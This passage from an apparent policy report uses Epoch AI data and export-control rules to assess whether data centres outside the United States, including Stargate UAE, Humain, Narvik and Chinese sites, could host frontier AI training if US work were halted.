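China has a lot of electricity but gets much less computing from each megawatt. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, needs 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Nusajaya gets about 2.6 times as much compute per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes an even less efficient site, where 169 megawatts support only 32,000 H100e. Its chips are probably H20s, whose arithmetic speed Nvidia cut to stay within US export limits. The H20 still has fast memory, so Zhangbei is likely to be better at serving users than its H100e figure suggests. Power alone is a very poor guide to what these sites could train, since it would rank Zhangbei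 level with Horinger and well above Waltham Cross.

Horinger is Huawei's flagship AI data centre. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it will have roughly 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute once another building opens, which Epoch AI expects in late December. The buildings already operating have about 5.5 percent. Cottier and Bye expect the site to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

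Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger has also come down. The September copy of the data listed the site at 117,000 H100e. Epoch AI then assumed that each building began operating three months after its structure was complete, which would have put Building 4 in operation by July 2025. Later analysis of the images showed a crane still over the building in March 2026 and no vapour above its cooling towers, so Epoch AI moved the opening to May 2026. Its estimate for the newest buildings at Nusajaya depends on a similar assumption, but allows six months for fitting-out.

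Bayin Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists four operating buildings there and speculatively identifies ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the owner and user of the chips. The campus operator, VNET, has described it as a place for training large language models, so it is more likely to have a network suited to training than a site for serving models would be.

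American researchers would have trouble getting access to any of these Chinese sites, even with Beijing's approval. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand so far exceeds supply. The Americans would compete with Chinese laboratories for the same chips.

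### Why a cluster on the map may not be available

At least three parties usually have a say in a foreign data centre: the company that runs the building, the company that owns the chips, and the company that uses them. In Norway, Bulk Infrastructure runs the building at Øvrebø and CoreWeave owns the chips. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* assumes that CoreWeave has leased the entire building, and lists OpenAI as a possible user. Two hundred researchers with funding could not rent computing power there until the current user left.

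Customers often take the space in a data centre before it opens, because a large site costs billions of dollars and lenders want to see a customer with a long contract before they finance it. For example, Microsoft is the likely user of a data centre still under construction near Narvik, in northern Norway, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway*. A big, new and completely empty cluster is therefore rare.

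DayOne posted a video of the finished Batam site, where Oracle probably owns the chips, so DayOne seems to rent out space there to other companies for their hardware. Nusajaya may have the same arrangement, with the unknown owner of the chips renting space. Whether the researchers could use any of those chips would depend on that owner's contracts.

Some chips are never for rent. Epoch AI describes three main uses for the chips of the largest cloud companies, the hyperscalers: renting them to customers, running the company's own AI laboratory, and powering products such as search and advertising. Google does all three, so it may be using part of Waltham Cross for work it would be very reluctant to interrupt. Meta has no cloud division, while Oracle rents out most of its AI chips.

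Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The similarity to the 72 percent located in the United States is a coincidence, because the hyperscalers also build abroad and other companies also own chips in the United States.

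The hyperscalers must have a fair amount of compute abroad. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, which isn't one of the five, and makes up nearly 5 percent of a world total of 32 million. The hyperscalers can therefore own at most about 67 of the 72 percentage points located in the United States. That leaves them nearly 4 points elsewhere, or about a fifth of all compute outside the United States and China. This estimate is rough because the two percentages have different dates, but the true fraction is probably higher, since CoreWeave and others also have American sites. In the table, American companies own or probably own the chips at three of the five sites outside the United States and China.

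Ownership matters because the law that halted the work would be American, and the US government has far more influence over a Google data center in England than over a British company's data center next door. Location matters too, because a ban on large training runs on US soil would apply to foreign-owned compute there. For example, Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, leases a cluster of about 72,000 H100e beside Lake Ontario in New York State.

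A cluster's location also doesn't show who uses it. Pilz and colleagues point out that customers anywhere can reach many of these systems through cloud services. For example, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's supply at 2.8 million H100 equivalents in early 2026, including chips that Chinese companies use in other countries.

### Sovereign projects with American suppliers

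Many governments want AI computing that no foreign power can switch off, and companies market new data centres to them as "sovereign". Most of these projects still depend on American companies, so they may suit researchers leaving the United States less well than the label suggests.

Clusters abroad depend on the United States first of all for chips. Epoch AI's ownership data cover five chip makers, and four of them (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) are American. The fifth, Huawei, has just postponed selling abroad. Firmus, for example, owns its Melbourne cluster, so no hyperscaler controls the machines, but all 18,400 chips it has announced there come from Nvidia. They will keep working if Washington objects to a tenant, but Firmus would need American approval or goodwill to get more.

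Other projects also have an American customer. The British company Nscale presented Stargate Norway as sovereign infrastructure for Europe. Its partners in the project are the Norwegian group Aker and OpenAI. If OpenAI takes most of the capacity, Norway would gain jobs and some influence over the site, but it would not have a large cluster to lend to OpenAI's former employees.

### What the inventory leaves out

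Epoch AI's public list began with 13 American sites that held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By December 2026 the list had 99 sites and covered about 46 percent, slightly more than in September. More than half of the world's AI compute is therefore at sites not on the list.

The gap is larger abroad. The five sites in the table outside the United States and China hold about 890,000 H100e, 15 percent of the 5.8 million that the customs data imply. Some of the rest is at other known sites, such as DayOne's Kempas campus. Much of it may be in data centres below 100 megawatts, which Epoch AI says it is more likely to miss. Epoch AI also mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Outside the United States, analysts often have no building permits to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses a data centre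 in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, as one of two tests of what images can reveal without permits.

Large clusters in China are the hardest to identify. The three Chinese sites in the table account for about 7 percent of the country's estimated compute. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on clusters up to July 2025, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they lacked information. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, and the owners of those chips have good reason not to disclose them.

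Missing a single site of 20,000 H100e would change the assessment only a little, but missing one as big as Nusajaya would change it a lot. Analysts are fairly unlikely to have missed one that large outside China, since such a campus needs hundreds of megawatts from the local grid and takes years to build in plain view. An outsider could more easily overlook one in China, where permits and company statements are harder to get.

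## How soon new capacity could open in the Gulf and elsewhere

Nusajaya took more than three years to grow from cleared land to its present size. A government that wanted to build something similar for the two hundred researchers could expect to wait about as long, unless it had already started. Several governments have announced such projects. Those planned for Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia alone total more than 11 gigawatts, about nine times the IT power of Colossus 2, but little of that capacity is known to be running.

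### From an announcement to a usable cluster

Developers announce a data centre, raise the money, construct the buildings, connect the power, install the chips and open it to tenants. These stages overlap, since a developer can order chips during construction, but a project can stall at any of them. An assessor therefore has to find out which stage each planned megawatt has reached and whether it could open before the slowdown ends.

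Announcements are the least reliable guide to when new capacity will open. According to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which draws on satellite monitoring, nearly 600 American projects totaling more than 30 gigawatts were once due to open in 2026. By April, only about 200 of them, with around 10 gigawatts, still looked likely to open on time. Some of the others will open later, but the original list overstated the capacity likely to open in 2026 by about a factor of three.

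The next obstacle is money. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes on computing hardware. A backer who has raised $2 billion for a one-gigawatt site has less than 5 percent of the typical cost. Financing may not be a serious problem for the largest laboratories. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a study that found financing unlikely to be the first constraint on Anthropic's expansion. But a group of two hundred researchers with no product or revenue would be a much greater credit risk.

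Construction times for the AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). CoreWeave's small Norwegian site took about 18 months, according to Globaia's copy of the data. OpenAI's much larger campus in Abilene, Texas, was due to take around two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. SynMax found that large campuses are often built as fast as small ones.

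The fastest known case is Colossus 1, which xAI reportedly built in 122 days after being told it would take two years. Quartz (2026) reported that its successor, Colossus 2, was on course to reach a gigawatt in about 12 months. Meta saved time in 2025 by installing chips in climate-controlled tents while the concrete for the permanent buildings was still curing. At one site it had the first structures up eight weeks after it began clearing the land.

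Supplying power to a data center often takes longer than constructing the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the building's shell in most American markets and a national average of four years for the power supply. Developers can shorten the wait by generating their own electricity, as at Abilene, where the plan was to start on gas and connect to the grid later.

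Data centers may also have to wait for chips. According to *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor newsletter by ambitioncapital, Nvidia allocates its most advanced chips to customers who commit 12 to 18 months ahead. If that is right, a newcomer who ordered in January could wait until the following year, even with an empty building ready. Installation takes time too, and Epoch AI allows 150 days from the completion of a roof to the start of operation for interior work, racks and networking.

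Even a finished cluster may have no room for new customers. In 2025 the chief executive of Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, said it had sold all the capacity at its existing data centres and those under construction, according to Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* cites OpenAI's withdrawal from a planned expansion at Abilene as evidence that plans can also change after construction begins.

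### Stargate UAE

The biggest project outside the United States is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned five-gigawatt campus, starting with a one-gigawatt data centre called Stargate UAE.

G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the project, and its subsidiary Khazna is building it. G42 is paying for the buildings, while OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. The two hundred researchers would have to persuade both companies to give up a cluster OpenAI has been waiting for since 2025.

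Sorting the campus by stage removes most of it:

| Part of the plan | IT power | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Whole campus | 5,000 MW | announced |
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | partners named, most buildings not visibly started in November 2025 |
| First two buildings | 200 MW | under construction, due December 2026 |
| In operation on 18 November 2026 | 0 MW | |

Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts to supply 253,000 H100e, which matches the 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips the partners have planned. Under the worked example's assumptions, that is enough for about 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The first phase alone could complete a run bigger than Grok 4's in that time, and one the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about four and a half months.

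Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt will provide 2.02 million H100e at the start of 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. That is within the range of 0.7 to 2.6 million for keeping pace with the 2026 frontier, and a 90-day run on all of it could reach 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The projection implies better chips by then, so the final 800 megawatts would supply far more compute per megawatt than the first 200. But the frontier will probably have moved by 2028, when Epoch AI projects that the largest site in the world will have 3.7 million H100e.

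The evidence for the 2028 date is thin. Epoch AI's newest image of the site is from November 2025, when two buildings were partly complete and there was no clear sign of any others. To estimate when the first two would be ready, its analysts compared them with a similar data centre in Ajman, another of the emirates, which is itself more than a year late. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind Ajman's but were going up faster.

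Epoch AI's optimistic case assumes that construction of the remaining eight 100-megawatt buildings starts in December 2025 and takes 18 months, which would complete the gigawatt by the third quarter of 2027. Its median estimate is January 2028, which allows for staggered starts. If construction of the eight buildings did not start until January 2027 and still took 18 months, the full gigawatt would be ready in July 2028 at the earliest. G42's own forecast was later than Epoch AI's. In October 2025 it expected to finish in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025).

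The first phase of Stargate UAE has slipped slightly from one of its targets. In December 2025 the head of the Abu Dhabi investor Mubadala promised it for the third quarter of 2026, according to *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025). More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. Khazna now gives the fourth quarter, which still fits the original promise of the end of 2026. When Mubadala made its statement, the UAE had only "a couple of thousand" of the chips, so filling the halls was a bigger task than the construction progress suggested, though Washington has since eased its export rules for the country.

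### How much electricity the campus would use

The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that data centres in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, out of national demand of 173 TWh, according to a press release published as IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026). How much Stargate UAE would add depends partly on its overhead and average load. Epoch AI finds that cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent to IT power, and that a data centre's average consumption is usually 60 to 80 percent of its capacity.

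One gigawatt running all year would use 8.8 TWh. Allowing for overhead and average load, Stargate UAE would need roughly 6 to 11 TWh a year, or 4 to 6 percent of the UAE's 2025 demand. That is 2 to 3.5 times what all the country's data centres used in 2025. The first 200 megawatts would need 1.3 to 2.1 TWh a year.

A grid of this size can absorb the first phase, and probably the full gigawatt if the utility adds generation in time. Supplying the five-gigawatt campus would be much harder. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that it could consume the equivalent of a quarter of current demand, which matches five gigawatts running continuously. In March 2026 Wood Mackenzie forecast that all the country's data centres would use only a little over 6 TWh in 2030. Either that forecast leaves out most of Stargate UAE, or Wood Mackenzie does not expect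 it to run near full size by then.

The Gulf also has little existing capacity to build on. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026) puts the UAE's operating data centres at 476 megawatts, the most of any Gulf country. The planned campus would be more than ten times as large.

### What the Iran war changed

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Satellite images in July showed damage to two data centres in Bahrain that Iran had claimed to have hit with missiles. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that a spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guard called the July target an information-processing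 asset of the enemy. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

Iran has threatened Stargate UAE directly. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of what they claimed was the cluster's construction site. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters, as reported in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

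Reuters' sources also said the UAE would probably build a network of data centres around the country, some of them underground, instead of a single campus of 26 square kilometres. Officials were considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, and the new plan included interceptors against drones and missiles. The first phase of the campus would go ahead as planned, with some added protection. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision, or how the changes would affect costs and dates.

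G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned, but that the project's specifics were under continuous review. Khazna said that it was on track for the fourth quarter and had seen no fall in customer demand. Both statements are consistent with Reuters' account, whose sources also expected the first phase to continue, but neither includes a date for the other 800 megawatts. Both companies also have customers and investors to reassure, so a new satellite image would be better evidence of progress than their statements.

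Protecting a data centre need not add much to its cost. A security company quoted by Fattah and colleagues estimates that walls and protection for servers add 5 to 7 percent, which would be at most $2.7 billion for Stargate UAE. Air defences and underground halls would cost more. Delay could be a bigger problem than the expense, since each new site would need its own groundworks and power connection.

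Spreading the campus across multiple sites would also make large training runs harder, though perhaps not by much, because the sites would be fairly close together and could have a single owner. But if only the first 200 megawatts end up in one place, the largest cluster would have about 253,000 H100e rather than two million.

### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Humain's plans are larger than Stargate UAE's but less far along. It intends to build more than six gigawatts, and DIGITIMES gives a Saudi target of up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2034. Fattah and colleagues reported in September that Humain was raising an initial $2.5 billion. At $44 billion per gigawatt, including chips, that would pay for about 57 megawatts, or about 1 percent of the target. Humain could borrow against the money and sign up partners, but it would still need much more.

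Humain's first sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, were due in the second quarter of 2026 with a combined capacity of up to 100 megawatts, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). In October 2026 Humain announced a programme with Nvidia to install around 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, beginning in the fourth quarter, with larger installations from mid-2027. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) mentions this alongside Humain's earlier plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips and its 500-megawatt project with xAI. None of these announcements states how much capacity Humain has running now.

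If the 27,000 chips are as fast as the GB300s planned for Abu Dhabi, they will supply about 68,000 H100 equivalents. A cluster of that size would be useful for repeating the training of a smaller 2025 model, provided that all the chips are in one place and Humain has not already sold them.

### Europe, India and Southeast Asia

Europe's next large cluster should open in Narvik, Norway, at about the same time as Abu Dhabi's. Epoch AI projects that two of its buildings will reach 265,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, using 92 megawatts of IT power. That is more than twice as much compute per megawatt as the first phase of Stargate UAE, presumably because Narvik's chips are newer. With the chips expected in Abu Dhabi, the same power would support about 116,000 H100 equivalents.

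Land clearing at Narvik began by July 2023, but construction of the first building did not begin until August 2025, and nothing was running in July 2026. Nscale, the likely owner of the chips, plans 230 megawatts there, with another 290 later. Power is cheap and the site has room to grow, so the main limit for newcomers is that Microsoft is likely to be using the chips.

Elsewhere in Europe the grid is a bigger problem. MUFG (2026) describes long queues for power and a shortage of land in the established data-centre cities, which are pushing new projects towards the Nordic countries and southern Europe. National supply would not rule out a single large site, but getting enough electricity to one place is difficult. Epoch AI calculates that 3.3 gigawatts, the planned size of Microsoft's largest American site, would take about 5 percent of France's power generation and 9 percent of Britain's.

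The European Union plans five "AI gigafactories" with at least 100,000 H100e each. A €20 billion fund will cover about a third of the capital cost, according to the European policy institute interface, and other investors have to find the rest. A gigafactory of the minimum size could complete 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That would be enough for a training run the size of Claude Opus 4's, but one the size of Grok 4's would take five and a half months.

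Google announced in October 2025 that it would invest about $15 billion over five years in a gigawatt-scale site at Visakhapatnam, India. At Epoch AI's estimate of the typical cost, that would pay for about a third of a gigawatt, including chips. Anyone hoping to restart halted work there would face a long construction schedule and an American owner.

Southeast Asia has done better at turning plans into working data centers. Nusajaya's first two buildings were running about 18 months after land clearing began, and DayOne appears to have added eight more in the following 21 months. Further growth there depends on American chips, and the suspected smuggling through Malaysia gives the US government a reason to examine new orders closely.

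### Pauses of months and pauses of years

Suppose a US slowdown begins in January 2027. The table lists the main foreign capacity that might open around or after that date.

| Project | Expected opening | H100e | Likely user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, Norway | end of 2026 | 265,000 | Microsoft |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | December 2026 | 253,000 | OpenAI |
| Humain with Nvidia | in phases from late 2026 | about 68,000 | not announced |
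| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | January 2028 or later | 2,021,000 | OpenAI |
| EU gigafactories | no firm date | at least 100,000 each | European developers |

If the slowdown lasts six months, nobody can build a large cluster in time to use it. Even at the speed of Colossus 1, construction would take four of the six months and leave too little time for a 90-day run. The researchers would have to find chips already installed, and do so within about three months. They could probably find enough for algorithm research, which needs at most 16,000 H100e, but would struggle to find enough to keep pace with the frontier. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes the same pattern in the industry's history. Developers went from renting small amounts of compute to buying tens of thousands of chips and then to building whole data centres.

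A two-year slowdown could be long enough to build new capacity and use it. If a host country broke ground in the first month and took 18 months, as in southern Norway, the researchers would have half a year left for a large training run. The host would need to order the chips almost immediately and already have a power supply. In a slowdown of three years or more, it could build a whole campus for the purpose. By Epoch AI's median estimate, Stargate UAE will take about 31 months from land clearing to a full gigawatt.

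How long investors expect the slowdown to last may matter as much as its actual length. Few would spend $38 billion on a computing site for displaced American researchers if they thought the researchers could go home before it opened. A law that Congress had to renew every six months could therefore cause less building abroad than a permanent law, even if both ended after the same number of years. Investors would be more willing to build if the site could make money from other customers afterwards, but then they might have built it anyway, and the slowdown would have changed only who used it.

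Advance notice, however, would give backers time to build abroad before a pause began, which an emergency order would not. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, about as long as CoreWeave's Norwegian site took to build. If backers broke ground the day such a law passed, they could have a cluster ready when it came into force, and work halted by even a six-month pause could move there.

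### Whether the Gulf could shorten the wait

If any region could build data centres quickly enough to matter even in a short pause, it would probably be the Gulf. Before the war it had available power, capital, government support and close ties with the United States, according to a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything*. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals in July, during the war. If MGX spent all of it on data centres, it would pay for about 1.1 gigawatts at the typical cost given by Epoch AI.

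American data centre builders also face growing obstacles at home. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. It adds that imports met 71 percent of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and that new restrictions on foreign grid equipment could cause delays. These obstacles could move capacity to the Gulf even without a slowdown in AI work, so more would already be there if a slowdown came.

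Data centers in the Gulf have so far been built at ordinary speed. If the first phase of Stargate UAE opens in December, it will have taken 18 months from land clearing, the same as CoreWeave's site in Norway and slower than the best American projects. The Ajman project is over a year late. The Gulf's cheap energy is also only a small advantage. Saving five cents per kilowatt-hour on a one-gigawatt cluster would come to between $300 million and $500 million a year, about 1 percent of the cost of building it. Having enough power at the site without a four-year wait is worth much more.

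Opinions differ on how much the Iran war has hurt the Gulf's prospects. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that the fundamentals have not changed and governments will continue with their plans. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* expects the UAE to stay active but to look abroad for more of its sites. G42 already has four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, but an American ban on large training runs would cover its US capacity. It also has plans in France, Italy and Kazakhstan.

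Private investors have been more cautious than governments. Pure Data Center Group paused its investment decisions in the region, according to The Next Web. President Trump has also threatened to tax companies that build abroad, and MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes this as a further risk to $153 billion of planned projects. The Gulf's governments can probably finish what they have started, but the later and larger phases depend on foreign customers who now have reasons to hesitate.

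Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers, the Gulf's projects could end up as "high-tech real estate with empty servers". A host government that had spent billions on a campus with no tenants would have a strong reason to let the two hundred researchers use it.

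## What US law can stop: chip exports and a departing company

A host government could offer the two hundred researchers an empty campus with electricity, but it would still need chips. The main suppliers are American, and US export law lets Washington restrict where their chips go, even if the chips never enter the United States. In late 2026, Washington uses this power mainly against China and a few dozen other countries, and hardly at all in the places where American researchers would be most likely to settle.

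### How US law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

The Export Administration Regulations are the American rules for exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Violators can be fined or imprisoned.

Suppose Nvidia designs a chip in California, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it, and a server maker in Asia mounts it in a rack and ships the rack to Abu Dhabi, in the UAE. The seller has to work through the regulations in order.

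1. Do the regulations cover the chip? They cover American-made goods, and the foreign direct product rule adds many goods that foreign factories make with US technology. Roughly, a foreign-made chip counts if it comes directly from certain US technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does. Nvidia's chips qualify, because engineers design them with American software and TSMC makes them partly on American machines.
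2. How does BIS classify it? The most powerful AI chips have the number 3A090.a, and servers containing them are 4A090.a. Weaker AI chips come under 3A090.b.
3. Do the destination, the recipient or the users require a licence? Any one of them can. So can the purpose, if it involves weapons or military intelligence.
4. If so, will BIS grant one? The departments of State, Defense and Energy also review applications, according to S&P Global (2026). Approval usually comes with conditions. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) mentions requirements for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing diversion that UAE companies had to meet under earlier approvals.
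5. What happens after delivery? Sending the chip on from the UAE to a third country is a re-export. Passing it to a different user inside the UAE is an in-country transfer. Either can require new permission.

Because of the last step, G42 could not simply sell its chips to the two hundred researchers in the building next door.

BIS has applied the same idea even more widely to chipmaking machines. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes a December 2024 rule that lets BIS control a machine built anywhere in the world if it contains a single American chip.

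### From the first controls to the diffusion rule

The US first imposed broad controls on AI chip sales to China in October 2022, and BIS extended them in October 2023. Since November 2023 BIS has also required a licence to sell these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. Selling to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore requires a licence, although selling to a Malaysian company does not.

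In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have controlled the most powerful chips worldwide. According to Rhodium Group, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could have kept buying freely, China and other embargoed countries would have faced an effective ban, and everyone else could have bought chips up to a cap, with extra conditions. American hyperscalers would have had to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

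No other US rule has come as close to dealing with relocation to friendly countries. Malaysia, Indonesia and the UAE were in the capped tier, so sites as large as Nusajaya and Stargate UAE would have needed special authorisation. But Norway, Britain and Australia were among the eighteen partners, and the rule would not have restricted their chip purchases.

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. But BIS never formally removed the text, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) considers the rule still legally in effect. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that GAO cannot make BIS enforce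 anything.

BIS sent a draft replacement to the White House in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to write a replacement.

The withdrawal also caused confusion about the rules for Chinese companies. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, argues that the withdrawal let them buy high-end AI components without a licence for more than a year. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, says that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies still applies, but that genuine data-centre operators need not stop using chips they already have. This could matter at Nusajaya, where the unknown owner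 of the chips would need a licence to buy more if it has a Chinese parent.

### Who needs a licence in late 2026

The worldwide licence requirement is still in the regulations, but BIS enforces only part of it. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS requires licences for three groups of countries that it considers risky for reasons of national security, missile technology or arms embargoes, except some close partners in those groups. It also requires them for companies with a parent in an embargoed country or Macau and, with exceptions, for the UAE.

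The US has somewhat eased its controls on chip exports to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review license applications for certain chips case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them. Examples include the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X (Loveless, 2026, *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*).

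The table applies these rules to a new company that the two hundred researchers might set up with backers from the host country.

| Host country | What BIS enforces | Could the new company buy the best chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, Britain, Australia or Malaysia | licences for companies with a parent in China or a similar country | yes, without a licence |
| UAE | licences for everyone not on an approved list | with a licence or a place on the list |
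| Saudi Arabia | licences for all buyers | with a licence |
| China | licences for all buyers | almost certainly not, though perhaps chips of the H200 class |

The first row shows why export controls written against China don't stop work from restarting in a friendly country. These controls depend on the buyer's nationality and location, and on a short list of military uses. Two hundred American engineers training a civilian model in Oslo would meet none of these criteria, so Nvidia could sell them chips without applying for a license, and BIS would have no chance to refuse.

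The controls do make it harder to move to China itself, and they limit who could finance the project. If a Chinese investor became the new company's ultimate parent, every chip purchase would need a licence, even if the company were based in Norway.

### The terms for the UAE

Until July 2026, selling advanced chips in the UAE required individual licences. In November 2025 the Trump administration approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 systems or their equivalent for each of the two main Gulf buyers, one in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026). If a system means one chip, the UAE buyer's allowance equals about 89,000 H100 chips in computing power, roughly a third of what the first phase of Stargate UAE needs. Microsoft and OpenAI had to wait months for their licences.

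A BIS rule that took effect on 10 July moved the UAE out of two restrictive country groups and into one with close American partners. This would ordinarily have ended enforcement of the licence requirement for most AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a short list of recipients.

| Recipient | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | no licence needed |
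| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | no licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | no licence needed |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company | licence needed, with a promise of favourable review |
| Everyone else, including Anthropic | licence needed |

Some accounts overstate the change. MGX still has to apply for each licence, but *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* (Varghese, 2026) lists it with G42 and Core42 among the companies that benefit.

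The exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user are on the list. Stargate UAE qualifies because G42 and OpenAI are both on it, but a new company that bought its own chips would not. The company could ask to be added, and the Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The UAE government could not easily help by buying the chips itself, because its exemption excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees. Whether someone who only rents chips over a network counts as an end user is a separate legal question.

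G42's exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. To keep their approved status after that, G42 and Core42 must either "become U.S. companies" or apply again. BIS has not defined what the first option means, according to Morgan Lewis. The first phase of Stargate UAE is due before the deadline, but the remaining 800 megawatts are due well after it, so G42 will probably need US approval again before it can fill most of the site.

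This gives the US government more control over new chips in Abu Dhabi than in Norway, even though it has just relaxed the rules for Abu Dhabi. If it wanted to keep relocated work out of the UAE, it could leave the new company off the list and let G42's exemption lapse. To keep the work out of Norway, it would first have to introduce a restriction.

### How quickly Washington could tighten the rules

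The US government could tighten chip export controls within days. The simplest step would be for BIS to resume enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. It stopped with a press release and could presumably resume in much the same way. Changes to the export regulations are also exempt from the public consultation and waiting period that most US regulations go through. The UAE rule, for example, took effect four days before its official publication.

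BIS can also target a single company. It can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to sell to it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, cites guidance that companies may be added to the list for training certain AI models for Chinese parties, even if nobody broke an export rule. BIS can also send an American supplier an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells it that particular sales need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

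In a letter to Anthropic dated 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could have access to the company's Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos.

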